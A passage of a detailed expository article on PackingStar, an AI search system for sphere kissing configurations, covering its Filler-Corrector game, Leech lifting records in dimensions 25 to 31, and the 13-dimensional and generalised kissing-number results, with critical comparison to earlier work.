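The unit-length test is older than PackingStar. Szöllősi used the same equation in *A note on five dimensional kissing arrangements* (2023). He fixed a set of independent vectors and a finite set of cosines, then found every unit vector whose cosines with the fixed vectors were all in that set. From these candidates, he looked for the largest group in which no two spheres overlap. In five dimensions, a variant that started from four vectors gave only 78 candidates, and standard software found that the largest groups had 36 members. Adding the four starting vectors made 40, which matched the record. Two of the four largest groups gave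 a previously unknown arrangement.

Ma and colleagues cite this note but describe their own use of cosine sets as fundamentally different, because their construction relies only on cosines. But the two methods generate candidates in almost the same way. The larger difference is that PackingStar has to learn which candidates to try, because an exhaustive search is easy with 78 candidates but infeasible with billions.

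### The hexagon, worked in full

The plane is small enough to work through by hand. Start with two vectors at 0 and 60 degrees, whose cosine is 1/2, and let both C₁ and C₂ be {−1, −1/2, 1/2}. There are already n = 2 rows, so these two vectors are the core:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 |

Its inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. If a new vector has cosines a and b with the two core vectors, its squared length is therefore (4/3)(a² − ab + b²). This equals 1 exactly when

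a² − ab + b² = 3/4.

With three values on the list there are nine pairs to try.

| a | b | a² − ab + b² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Too long |
| −1 | −1/2 | 3/4 | Vector at 180° |
| −1 | 1/2 | 7/4 | Too long |
| −1/2 | −1 | 3/4 | Vector at 240° |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | Too short |
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Vector at 120° |
| 1/2 | −1 | 7/4 | Too long |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/4 | Vector at 300° |
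| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Too short |

Exactly four pairs pass. The test rules out pairs like the one in the last row, where a cosine of 1/2 to both core vectors would mean a coin that touches both of the first two. In the plane, the only vector with those inner products points halfway between the core vectors, at 30 degrees, and its length is about 0.58 instead of the required 1, so no such coin exists. In three dimensions, we could bring the length up to 1 by adding a component at right angles to the plane, which would give a ball in one of the hollows described above.

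If the Filler next adds the vector at 120 degrees, G′ has a single row, (−1/2, 1/2), and multiplying it by the inverse of the core gives (−1, 1). The third cosine of any further vector is therefore b − a. This is 1/2 for the vector at 180 degrees, −1/2 for the one at 240 and −1 for the one at 300, all of which are in C₂. Adding the vector at 120 degrees again would make b − a equal to 1, which is not in C₂, so the rule that keeps spheres apart also prevents duplicates.

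The Filler can add the remaining three vectors in any order. After that, each of the four pairs repeats a vector already in the matrix, so no move is left and the game ends with six rows. Sorting the vectors by angle gives the matrix of the six pennies.

### What the Corrector removes

The Filler can't make a mistake from that start, but it can in three dimensions. When six balls form a ring around the central one, there are six hollows on top of the ring. Neighbouring hollows are too close together for both to hold a ball, so three balls fit if they go into every other hollow. But if the list includes 1/3, the Filler may instead put two balls into opposite hollows, which have that cosine between them. Each of the four remaining hollows is then next to an occupied one, so none has room for a third ball. Taking out one of the two balls makes room for two others.

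The Corrector looks for such removals. When the Filler has finished, the Corrector examines the whole matrix and chooses a set I of rows to keep, along with the matching columns. The reduced matrix G_{I,I} needs no further check, because removing spheres from a valid configuration can't make the others overlap. The Filler then continues from the reduced matrix. The Corrector can only delete a vector with all its cosines, not change an individual cosine, although Ma and colleagues often describe this step as correcting entries.

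The Corrector also always keeps the n rows of the core, so it cannot fix a bad start. Suppose we add 0 to the cosine set in the plane and start with two vectors at right angles. The unit-length condition becomes a² + b² = 1, and only (−1, 0) and (0, −1) satisfy it, so the game ends with four vectors in a square. The Corrector can remove the two new vectors, but the Filler can only put them back, so the game never reaches the hexagon. A game that starts from a single vector can still reach six vectors if the Filler picks 1/2 as the second cosine.

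Both players receive the same reward, the number of rows in the final matrix. (Version 3 of the preprint used the sum of the squares of the diagonal entries, which is equal because every diagonal entry is 1.) In training, the Corrector receives a score after each round of removing and refilling, proportional to the change in the number of rows. In the example with the hollows, removing one ball and adding two would count as a gain of one. Neither player can win at the other's expense, so this is a game only in the sense of game theory, where two decision-makers affect a common outcome.

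### Cutting a finished matrix into new starting points

PackingStar does not throw away a finished matrix. It cuts the matrix into blocks, which become the starting matrices of later games.

The program decides where to cut by counting how often each cosine occurs in each row and grouping the rows with identical counts. It then repeats this within each group, ignoring cosines with vectors outside the group, until all the rows in a group have the same counts. The rank of a group's matrix gives the number of dimensions the group occupies, and a new game usually takes place in that many dimensions. Before the game starts, the program reorders the rows so that an independent set of vectors comes first and can serve as the core.

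For example, in the arrangement of twelve balls with the upper three directly over the lower three, a ball in the ring has a cosine of 1/2 with four others, 0 with two, −1/2 with four and −1 with one. A ball above or below the ring also has a cosine of 1/2 with four others, but it has −1/3 with one and −5/6 with two, values that never occur for the ring, so the rule separates the ring from the other six balls. The ring is the hexagon, and its matrix has rank 2. The other six balls are at the corners of a triangular prism. Their matrix has rank 3, and they could start a new game in three dimensions.

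In the grocers' arrangement, every ball has the same counts as a ball in this ring, so the rule leaves all twelve in one block. Symmetry can thus prevent the rule from separating out smaller pieces, such as the same hexagon, which this arrangement also contains.

Restarting from a block mattered for the records in dimensions 25 to 31. Those constructions depend on sets of Leech vectors whose pairwise cosines are at most 1/4, and the largest set used in earlier constructions had 488 vectors. According to Ma and colleagues, PackingStar found many different sets of this size, including a highly symmetric one that contained a recognisable 16-dimensional piece. They broke up this set, restarted the search from that piece, and found a set of 496 vectors.

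### What a short list of cosines rules out

A game can end while there is still room for more spheres, because only certain cosines are allowed. For example, if −1/2 is the only cosine allowed in the plane, the game ends with three vectors 120 degrees apart, although each of the three gaps has room for another coin. Ma and colleagues call such a configuration "extremal with respect to C", where C is the set of allowed cosines. Similarly, when they call some of their arrangements provably optimal, they mean that no larger arrangement exists with the listed cosines.

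In five dimensions, a search limited to a short list of cosines would have missed several arrangements, though it could still have reached the record of 40 vectors. The familiar 40 vectors have the cosines −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. In 1967, John Leech found a different set of 40, which also has −3/4 and −1/4. Szöllősi's arrangement adds −4/5, −3/10 and 1/5 to the familiar four. He could find it because he required cosines from his list only between each new vector and the four starting vectors, and accepted any cosine up to 1/2 for the other pairs. Henry Cohn and Isaac Rajagopal have since described a fourth arrangement of 40 in *Variations on five-dimensional sphere packings* (2024).

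In 12 dimensions, allowing cosines outside the list produced a new record, beating the old one of 840 vectors. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, examined arrangements of 840 vectors that consist of two blocks of 60, each in its own six dimensions, and 720 vectors that link them. They showed that 48 of the 60 vectors in each block can move continuously while the other vectors stay in place, which gives infinitely many different arrangements of 840. A finite cosine set allows only finitely many Gram matrices of any given size, so a finite list can cover only a tiny part of this family.

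Takhanov and colleagues then started from one of these arrangements and added another vector, whose coordinates were each ±1/√12, with signs chosen at random. A standard optimisation program moved all 841 vectors at once, pushing the closest pairs apart. The largest cosine between any two vectors in the resulting arrangement is 0.499999937751, just under the limit of 0.5. No two of the outer spheres touch, so PackingStar's preliminary search, which adds only spheres that touch others, could not have produced this arrangement. An attempt with 842 vectors failed, with a largest cosine of about 0.5009.

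Takhanov and Yun also used cosines outside PackingStar's sets to improve on its results in dimensions 25 to 31. In most of these dimensions, they slightly rotated part of a PackingStar configuration, which changed many cosines to values that no short list would include and opened a gap for extra spheres. So far, people have found only one more sphere without the restriction in dimension 12, and between one and four more in dimensions 25 to 31, but much larger configurations with irregular cosines may exist. Because Takhanov and Yun started from PackingStar's configurations, it is also unclear whether an unrestricted search could have found those configurations.

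Ma and colleagues can relax the restriction by letting C₂ include every value up to 1/2, as Szöllősi in effect did. The number of candidates stays finite, because the first n cosines still come from a list and determine the others. But if the core and the list contain only rational numbers, the formula for g₂ produces only rational numbers too, so the search still couldn't produce the icosahedral arrangement of twelve balls, which has cosines of 1/√5 and −1/√5.

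## How were the larger arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 built?

Every kissing number record in these dimensions since 2011 comes from Leech lifting, which replaces some of the 196,560 shortest vectors in the Leech lattice with two or three tilted vectors each. PackingStar's seven records use the same method. It improved on earlier records by replacing more vectors, adding a few spheres that earlier constructions had left out, and, in dimensions 29 and 31, choosing better tilts.

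### One extra dimension

In 25 dimensions, the Leech vectors lie on the equator of a sphere. We can replace one of them, u, with two vectors directly north and south of it, at latitudes θ and −θ. Their coordinates are (cos θ u, sin θ) and (cos θ u, −sin θ), so both have length 1. Each replacement adds one sphere to the arrangement. We still need to find how large θ must be and which vectors we can replace together.

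The cosine of the angle between the two replacements of u is cos²θ − sin²θ, or 1 − 2 sin²θ. This is at most 1/2 only if sin²θ is at least 1/4, which means a latitude of at least 30 degrees.

Now suppose we also replace a second Leech vector v, whose cosine with u is c. The two northern replacements have a cosine of c cos²θ + sin²θ. At 30 degrees this is 3c/4 + 1/4, so c can be at most 1/3, and less at higher latitudes. No two Leech vectors have a cosine between 1/4 and 1/2, so c must be at most 1/4. If c is 1/4, the replacements are far enough apart as long as sin²θ is at most 1/3, which allows latitudes up to about 35.3 degrees.

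The other pairs are always far enough apart. The northern replacement of one vector and the southern replacement of another are further apart than the northern replacements of both, and the cosine between a replacement and a vector still on the equator is at most (cos θ)/2. So if S is a set of Leech vectors with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4, we can replace all of S at once and gain one sphere for each vector in S.

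The same method works on the six pennies. Every other penny gives a set of three with pairwise cosines of −1/2. Replacing each of these with one ball above the plane and one below, and keeping the other three, gives 3 + 6 = 9 balls around a central one in three dimensions. This arrangement is valid, but 12 balls can fit, so lifting the best arrangement in one dimension does not always give the best one in the next.

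### Several extra dimensions

With k extra dimensions, a vector can tilt in many directions instead of only north or south. Tilting u toward a unit vector t in the extra dimensions gives (√(1−s) u, √s t), where s is the share of the squared length in the extra dimensions.

The best case is to replace u with three vectors whose tilt directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the cosine between any two directions is −1/2. Two replacements of u have a cosine of (1 − s) − s/2, which is at most 1/2 only if s is at least 1/3. Two vectors from the same set S that tilt in the same direction can have a cosine as large as (1 − s)/4 + s, which is at most 1/2 only if s is at most 1/3. So s must be exactly 1/3, and each replacement has the form (√(2/3) u, √(1/3) t).

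One vector cannot be replaced by four at this tilt. The directions of the four replacements would need pairwise cosines of −1/2 or less, so the squared length of the sum of the four directions would be at most 4 − 6 = −2, which is impossible because a squared length cannot be negative.

The full construction uses several disjoint sets of Leech vectors, S₁, S₂ and so on, and any two vectors in the same set have a cosine of at most 1/4. The tilt directions are the vectors of a kissing configuration in the k extra dimensions. We divide them into groups T₁, T₂ and so on, each a triangle or a pair of opposite vectors. Every vector in S₁ tilts in all the directions in T₁, every vector in S₂ in all those in T₂, and so on. The remaining Leech vectors stay where they are.

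Finally, we can add vectors of the form (0, w), which lie entirely in the extra dimensions. They make up the auxiliary block, which must itself be a kissing configuration. The cosine between (0, w) and a tilted vector is the cosine between w and the tilt direction t, divided by √3, so it is at most 1/2 if w is at least 30 degrees from every tilt direction.

The table covers every kind of pair.

| Pair of vectors | Largest possible cosine |
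|---|---|
| Two replacements of the same Leech vector | 2/3 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Same set S, different Leech vectors, same tilt | 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2 |
| Same set S, different Leech vectors, different tilts | 2/3 × 1/4 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 0 |
| Different sets S | 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Tilted and untouched | √(2/3) × 1/2 ≈ 0.41 |
| Two untouched Leech vectors | 1/2 |
| Auxiliary and tilted | √(1/3) × √3/2 = 1/2 |
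| Auxiliary and untouched | 0 |
| Two auxiliary vectors | 1/2 |

The fourth row shows why the sets must not overlap. If two sets shared a Leech vector, two of its replacements could have tilt directions only 60 degrees apart, and the cosine between those replacements would be 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

Replacing each vector of S by |T| vectors gains |T| − 1 spheres, where |T| is the number of directions in the group. The size of the whole configuration is therefore

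196,560 + Σ(|T| − 1)|S| + the size of the auxiliary block.

A set S counts twice in this sum if it goes with a triangle and once if it goes with a pair. The total of these counts is the weight of the construction. When all the sets have the same size, the gain from lifting is the weight times that size.

In 26 dimensions, for example, the tilt directions form a hexagon, which splits into two triangles. PackingStar's configuration replaces two sets of 496 Leech vectors with 2,976 new vectors and leaves the other 195,568 unchanged. The auxiliary block adds six vectors, which form a second hexagon rotated 30 degrees from the first. The total is 195,568 + 2,976 + 6 = 198,550.

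The table lets anyone check one of these configurations without comparing all pairs of vectors. The 31-dimensional configuration has about 28 billion pairs, but it is enough to check about five million pairs inside the 42 sets, confirm that the sets do not overlap, and examine the few hundred vectors in the extra dimensions.

### From laminated lattices to lifting

From 1982 to 2011, the record arrangements in these dimensions came from laminated lattices, which mathematicians build by stacking layers of a lattice to make one in the next dimension. The 25-dimensional arrangement had all the Leech vectors on the equator, 48 vectors above it and 48 below, for a total of 196,656.

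In *Rigidity of spherical codes*, Cohn, Jiao and colleagues (2011) studied which arrangements of spheres lock together so that none can move. In the laminated arrangements, at least one sphere could move on its own. The number of spheres in these arrangements also grew so slowly from one dimension to the next that the team found it hard to believe they were optimal.

The team's first improvement in 25 dimensions kept all the Leech vectors on the equator. It took 70 vectors of the next-shortest length in the lattice and, in the direction of each, added one sphere to the north and one to the south, giving 196,700 spheres. The team then dropped the condition that every Leech vector stay on the equator, which led to lifting. Even a set S of 288 vectors, which they built by hand from a known error-correcting code, was enough to beat the laminated lattices in all seven dimensions. A computer search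 then found a set of 480, which gave larger records.

The arrangements above 25 dimensions required several sets that do not overlap, up to 51 in 31 dimensions. Symmetries of the Leech lattice can carry any of its shortest vectors to any other, so applying a random symmetry to S gives another valid set. On average, the new set shares 480 × 480/196,560, or about 1.2, vectors with the old one. Some copy must therefore share at most one, and because S contains the opposite of each of its vectors, the overlap is always even, so that copy shares none. As more sets are added, the average overlap grows and shared vectors have to be deleted. The argument guarantees only 426 vectors in the 51st set.

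Kallal, Kan and Wang began their 2016 work at PROMYS, a summer mathematics programme, on a problem that Henry Cohn had proposed. They kept the lifting formulas and looked for larger sets. Picking Leech vectors in a random order, and keeping each one that fits with those already chosen, gives a set of about 238 vectors on average. They found a set of 488 using simulated annealing, which also removes vectors at random, often at first and less often later, so that the search can escape dead ends.

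They also searched directly for the non-overlapping copies and found 24 of full size. The other 27 they needed in 31 dimensions were smaller, averaging about 477 vectors each.

| Dimension | Laminated lattices (1982) | Lifting with sets of up to 480 (2011) | Lifting with sets of up to 488 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 196,656 | 197,040 | 197,048 |
| 26 | 196,848 | 198,480 | 198,512 |
| 27 | 197,142 | 199,912 | 199,976 |
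| 28 | 197,736 | 204,188 | 204,368 |
| 29 | 198,506 | 207,930 | 208,272 |
| 30 | 200,046 | 219,008 | 219,984 |
| 31 | 202,692 | 230,872 | 232,874 |

The largest increase in every dimension came in 2011, when the method was new. In 31 dimensions it added 28,180 spheres, or about 14 per cent. The method stops being competitive in 32 dimensions, where Cohn and colleagues obtained 266,544 spheres, fewer than the existing record of 276,032.

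### Sets of 496

The set of 488 had no visible structure, and Kallal, Kan and Wang suspected that the best set would be more symmetrical. PackingStar's sets of 496 fit that guess. Ma and colleagues describe one that divides into 28 blocks of 16 vectors and one block of 48. Each block of 16 has two opposite vectors along each of eight perpendicular axes. The block of 48 has the same form with 24 axes.

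The blocks also fit a pattern in the Leech lattice, whose 24 coordinates can be divided into three groups of eight that have a special role in the Golay code. The 28 smaller blocks form three pieces, of 128, 128 and 192 vectors, and each piece has zeros in a different group. The piece of 192 is part of a set of 288 with the same structure as the one Cohn and colleagues built by hand in 2011, so PackingStar's larger set combines part of an old construction with other pieces that fit around it.

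The team's data files contain six sets of 496. Version 3 of the preprint conjectured that this size may be the largest possible and that the resulting 25-dimensional arrangement might be optimal. However, Takhanov and Yun have since added two spheres to that arrangement by lowering the tilted vectors to 30 degrees.

Cohn and colleagues used linear programming to prove that S has at most 850 vectors, which is far above 496. According to version 3, PackingStar's search for these sets allowed only the cosines −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4. Lifting also permits −1/2, so the search did not cover every eligible set.

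### More triangles

The second way to gain spheres is to divide the tilt directions into more triangles. A triangle uses three directions and adds 2 to the weight, while a pair uses two and adds 1, so the weight can be at most two-thirds of the number of directions.

| Dimension | Tilt directions | Groups in 2011 and 2016 | PackingStar's groups | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
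| 25 | 2 | 1 pair | 1 pair | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 triangles | 2 triangles | 4 | 4 |
| 27 | 12 | 2 triangles, 3 pairs | 2 triangles, 3 pairs | 7 | 7 |
| 28 | 24 | 8 triangles | 8 triangles | 16 | 16 |
| 29 | 40 | 8 triangles, 8 pairs | 12 triangles, 2 pairs | 24 | 26 |
| 30 | 72 | 24 triangles | 24 triangles | 48 | 48 |
| 31 | 126 | 24 triangles, 27 pairs | 42 triangles | 75 | 84 |

Cohn and colleagues chose the old groups by a general rule. The best known configurations in two, four and six dimensions divide into hexagons, each of which gives two triangles. In three, five and seven dimensions, they divided a slice one dimension lower in the same way and grouped the remaining points into opposite pairs. They did not expect the resulting bounds to be close to optimal.

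In five dimensions, we can improve on this rule by hand. The familiar 40 directions have two entries of 1 or −1 and three zeros, before scaling. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1, 0, 0) add to zero, so they form a triangle. If we set aside the four directions whose nonzero entries are in the first two places, the other 36 can be divided into 12 such triangles. The four we set aside form two opposite pairs, so the weight is 24 + 2 = 26. No division of 40 directions can have a greater weight, because two-thirds of 40 is less than 27.

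The seven-dimensional case is harder. PackingStar divided all 126 directions into 42 triangles, which gives the largest weight possible for that number. Ma and colleagues prove that such a division can't be found in the obvious way, by cutting the configuration into 21 hexagons. Their proof depends on whether certain numbers are odd or even, and it has a simple version in coordinates.

We can write the 126 directions with eight coordinates that add up to zero. In 56 of them, one entry is 1, one is −1 and the rest are 0. In the other 70, four entries are 1/2 and four are −1/2. The first type forms 28 opposite pairs. Each hexagon contains three opposite pairs. If two directions in a hexagon are 60 degrees apart, their difference is also in the hexagon, and the difference of two directions of the same type is always of the first type. So a hexagon contains either one or three pairs of the first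 type. The 126 directions therefore cannot be divided into 21 hexagons, because 21 odd numbers add up to an odd number and there are 28 pairs of the first type.

The best division into hexagons has 20 hexagons, with three opposite pairs left over. This would give a weight of 83, well above the old 75. PackingStar's division into 42 triangles reaches 84 because it never includes both a triangle and its opposite. Ma and colleagues do not have a conceptual explanation for this division.

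In 27 dimensions, however, PackingStar kept the old groups and missed a better choice. The 12 tilt directions can be those of the grocers' arrangement, which are also the directions along the six edges of a regular tetrahedron, counting both ways along each edge. Going anticlockwise round each of the four faces, as seen from outside, covers every edge once in each direction. The three steps round a face return to the start, so they add up to zero and form a triangle. This divides the 12 directions into four triangles and raises the weight from 7 to 8, which adds another 496 spheres.

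PackingStar's way of assembling the sets is not the best possible for this type of construction in 27 dimensions, where *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) gives a four-triangle configuration of 200,540 and then a larger one. Version 3 had said that the evidence strongly suggested it was the best possible. In the other six dimensions, the weights can't be improved without a larger set of tilt directions.

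### The seven records and where the gains came from

| Dimension | Old record | PackingStar | Gain | Gain in per cent | From larger sets | From more triangles | From the auxiliary block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.02 | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.03 | 56 | 0 | 12 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.07 | 128 | 0 | 24 |
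| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.59 | 192 | 992 | 40 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.21 | 384 | 0 | 72 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.35 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 |

The table calculates the gain from enlarging the sets at the old weight, then the gain from changing the weight. In 29 dimensions, the old weight was 24 and each set grew by 8 vectors, which adds 24 × 8 = 192 spheres. The new groups increase the weight by 2, which adds 2 × 496 = 992 spheres, and the auxiliary block adds 40. If the order were reversed, 16 of the triangles' 992 spheres would be counted under the larger sets instead.

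In 31 dimensions, the old record by Kallal, Kan and Wang was 286 spheres short of 196,560 + 75 × 488 = 233,160, because 27 of their sets fell short of 488. The 886 spheres in the table consist of these missing 286 and another 600 from raising the set size from 488 to 496. Part of the 286 could equally count as a benefit of the triangles, because PackingStar's division needs only 42 sets instead of 51, and fewer sets are easier to keep apart.

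PackingStar added 7,422 spheres across the seven dimensions. The extra triangles in dimensions 29 and 31 account for 5,456 of them, or nearly three-quarters. The larger sets of 496 improved all seven records but contributed only 1,686 spheres, because each set grew by less than 2 per cent. The auxiliary blocks contributed the remaining 280.

The percentages in the table look small partly because every configuration begins with the same 196,560 vectors. If we count only the spheres beyond that number, PackingStar's gain is about 15 per cent in 31 dimensions and about 10 per cent in 29, but only 1.6 per cent in 25. PackingStar added 152 spheres in 28 dimensions and 456 in 30, fewer than the 180 and 976 that the 2016 sets had added in the previous round.

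### What PackingStar inherited

The formula for the tilted vectors, the limit of 1/4 within each set and the division of the tilt directions into triangles and pairs all date from 2011. In 25 dimensions PackingStar changed only the set S. In dimensions 26, 27, 28 and 30 it also added the auxiliary block but left the groups as they were. It changed all three parts of the construction only in dimensions 29 and 31.

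Ma and colleagues present the auxiliary blocks, which the earlier papers did not use, as part of a new form of construction. The blocks are simple to add, though. In 26 dimensions, the second hexagon fits whichever Leech vectors are tilted, so adding it to the 2016 configuration would have raised that record from 198,512 to 198,518 without a new search.

Most vectors in each configuration also still come from the Leech arrangement. Even in 31 dimensions, where PackingStar changed the most, 175,728 of the 238,350 vectors are unchanged Leech vectors. Their spheres never touch those of the tilted vectors, because the cosine between the two kinds of vector is at most 0.41. Cohn and colleagues had pointed out in 2011 that this lack of contact prevents the arrangement from locking together, and Takhanov and Yun later used the extra room to add a few more spheres.

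Larger sets would improve the results of this template only to a limited extent. If sets of 850 vectors existed and 24 of them could be kept apart, the 30-dimensional construction would give 237,432 spheres, about 8 per cent more than PackingStar found but still far below the upper bound.

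## What did it find in dimension 13 and under stricter angle limits?

In 13 dimensions, PackingStar found an arrangement of 1,146 spheres in which every cosine is rational. The previous largest rational arrangement, from 1971, had 1,130. But Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson had reached 1,154 in 1999 without the restriction, so PackingStar did not raise the lower bound on K(13). Ma and colleagues give the existing record as 1,152 at one point in their revised text, but their table of kissing numbers and the list by Cohn and Li both have 1,154.

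Zinoviev and Ericson started from the arrangement of 1,130 spheres and shifted some of them slightly, which made some cosines irrational and left room for 24 more spheres. PackingStar's arrangement differs in structure from both.

### How the 1,146 spheres fit together

The 13 coordinates divide into a group of six and a group of seven. The best known kissing configurations in six and seven dimensions have 72 and 126 vectors. The 126 vectors split into nine blocks of 14, each with two opposite vectors along each of seven perpendicular axes. The 72 vectors split into nine blocks of eight, each with four perpendicular axes.

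The construction then pairs each block of eight with a block of 14. For every vector x in a block of eight and every vector x′ in its partner, it includes the vector (x, x′)/√2. This gives 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 vectors of length 1.

The cosine between (x, x′)/√2 and (y, y′)/√2 is the average of the cosine between x and y and the cosine between x′ and y′. If both halves differ, each of these cosines is at most 1/2, and so is their average. If only one half differs, the two vectors come from the same pair of blocks, so the halves that differ are perpendicular or opposite, and the average is at most (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

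The other 138 vectors each lie entirely in one group of coordinates, 54 in the group of six and 84 in the group of seven. Each is at least 45 degrees from all 72 or all 126 vectors in its own group, so its cosine with any of the 1,008 is at most 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. If we use the axes of one block of 14 as coordinate axes, the 84 are the vectors with two entries of 1/√2 or −1/√2 and five zeros.

Ma and colleagues worked out this recipe by analysing what PackingStar had found. It also reproduces several famous configurations.

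| Dimension | Split | Paired vectors | Extra vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 3 × 8 × 8 | 24 + 24 | 240 |
| 12 | 6 + 6 | 5 × 12 × 12 | 60 + 60 | 840 |
| 13 | 6 + 7 | 9 × 8 × 14 | 54 + 84 | 1,146 |
| 14 | 7 + 7 | 9 × 14 × 14 | 84 + 84 | 1,932 |
| 16 | 8 + 8 | 15 × 16 × 16 | 240 + 240 | 4,320 |

The total for dimension 8 is the exact kissing number. The totals for dimensions 14 and 16 equal the best known bounds, and the dimension 12 total of 840 was the record until Takhanov and colleagues found 841. Dimension 13 is the only row that falls short of an older record and the only one with unequal halves. Both halves must have the same number of blocks, so the six-dimensional half uses blocks of eight instead of the blocks of 12 it uses in dimension 12.

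### With and without opposites

The 1,008 vectors described above are antipodal, because −x and −x′ belong to the same blocks as x and x′. PackingStar also found a version that contains no vector's opposite. This version splits the 72 vectors into eight blocks of nine, each made of three equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes, and pairs them with eight of the nine blocks of 14, which again gives 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 vectors. A triangle never contains the opposite of one of its corners, so −x is in a different block from x, while −x′ is still in the same block as x′. The vector (−x, −x′)/√2 is therefore missing, and the smallest cosine among these vectors is −3/4 instead of −1.

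In both versions, each of the 1,008 spheres touches 98 others in the same part. Of these, 12 share its six-dimensional half, six share its seven-dimensional half and 80 share neither. The same 138 extra vectors, which come in opposite pairs, fit both versions.

Arrangements in which some vectors lack an opposite were already known, so version 3 of the preprint overstates the case when it says that they "fundamentally challenge long-held antipodal paradigms". In three dimensions, one of the arrangements of twelve balls described earlier has three balls directly above three others, and none of those six has an opposite. A well-known set of 27 vectors in six dimensions, described below, has no opposite pairs and is the largest possible for its angle limit. The 13-dimensional result is unusual for its scale, since 88 per cent of the vectors in a large and very regular kissing configuration lack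 an opposite.

### Why rational cosines still matter

Rational cosines make exact checking easier but are not required. PackingStar's records in dimensions 25 to 31 contain irrational cosines such as √6/6, which a computer can also handle exactly. The 1,154-sphere arrangement from 1999 also has irrational cosines and is just as valid.

Rational cosines also let a program sort configurations into families before they are complete. The simplest way uses the determinant of the core, the Gram matrix of the first n vectors. Choosing different core vectors from the same configuration only multiplies the determinant by the square of a rational number.

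In the plane, for example, two vectors at 60 degrees have a determinant of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and two perpendicular vectors have one of 1. Since 3/4 is not the square of a fraction, no rational configuration in the plane can contain both kinds of pair, so the game that started from a right angle could not reach the hexagon.

Ma and colleagues use finer labels of this type, called p-adic invariants. PackingStar records how large the configurations with each label become. When a label has led to small configurations many times, with little variation in size, the program abandons new attempts with that label.

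Version 3 also says that rational configurations make encoding and decoding more efficient in communications and may inspire denser arrangements. Adjusting a configuration of 1,130 spheres, for example, led to one with 1,154. A similar adjustment to the 1,146 spheres would have to make room for at least nine more to set a new record.

### More than 6,000 arrangements in 14 dimensions

PackingStar did not beat Ganzhinov's 1,932 in 14 dimensions, but version 3 reports more than 6,000 new arrangements of the same size. Asymmetric structures with the cosine −3/4 appear consistently among the thousands of variants PackingStar found in various dimensions.

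Some of the variety probably comes from free choices in the recipe above. The blocks in one half can be paired with those in the other in many ways. The 84 extra vectors in each half can be based on any of the 135 sets of seven perpendicular axes that the 126 vectors contain. Many of these choices give the same arrangement after a rotation, so multiplying the numbers of choices would overstate how many distinct arrangements there are.

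Dimension 12 also has a large family of this kind. Takhanov and Yun had earlier classified one type of 840-vector arrangement there and found 1,579, none of which can be rotated or reflected into another.

The new arrangements only match the existing bound of 1,932, but one of them might have room for another sphere, as Cohn and Li's variant of Leech's configuration did in 17 dimensions. In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun still credited the record in dimension 14 to Ganzhinov, so the new arrangements had apparently not led to a larger arrangement by then.

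### Seven records for stricter limits

PackingStar and the mathematicians who built on its results also raised seven lower bounds on generalised kissing numbers.

| Largest cosine | Dimension | Old bound | New bound | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 14 | 240 | 252 | 5.0 |
| 1/3 | 17 | 546 | 578 | 5.9 |
| 1/3 | 18 | 672 | 704 | 4.8 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 79 | 81 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 378 | 405 | 7.1 |
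| 1/4 | 21 | 554 | 567 | 2.3 |
| 1/5 | 22 | 338 | 352 | 4.1 |

In percentage terms, even the smallest of these gains is about as large as the biggest gain in dimensions 25 to 31. Of the old bounds, 554 comes from a 1995 paper by Ericson and Zinoviev, 546, 378 and 338 come from their 2001 book, and 240 comes from a 2024 paper by Ganzhinov and Patric Östergård. Far fewer people have worked on these problems than on the ordinary kissing number, which may have made the old bounds easier to beat.

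These seven bounds and the seven ordinary records make 14, so the 15 improvements in the revised abstract presumably include the 1,146 spheres in dimension 13.

According to version 3, the standard databases now include the team's results. The archived copy of Cohn's table of spherical codes dates from February 2024, so it shows the records as they stood before PackingStar.

The 252 vectors in 14 dimensions reuse the blocks of 14 vectors. The coordinates divide into two groups of seven. In the first group, there are seven sets of three positions, and any two sets share exactly one position. Putting 1/√3 or −1/√3 in each position of a set, and zeros elsewhere, gives 7 × 8 = 56 vectors. Each of the seven positions also gets a different one of the nine blocks, leaving two unused. The other 7 × 2 × 14 = 196 vectors have 1/√3 or −1/√3 in one position of the first group, zeros in the other six,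 and √(2/3) times a vector from that position's block in the second group. No cosine between two vectors exceeds 1/3. For example, two of the 196 vectors that use different positions have a cosine of at most 2/3 × 1/2. Ma and colleagues found that different choices of blocks lead to three different arrangements.

The 352 vectors in 22 dimensions lie along 176 lines, and any two of these lines meet at the same angle. Mathematicians already knew this system of lines, but no one had noticed that it gave a record for the limit 1/5. Version 3 credits the improvement to people inspired by PackingStar's structures.

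### Two layers and two poles: 578

The arrangement of 578 vectors in 17 dimensions has a layer of 288 vectors on each side of the equator and one vector at each pole. The layers come from a known set of 288 vectors in 16 dimensions with no cosine above 1/4 between any two vectors.

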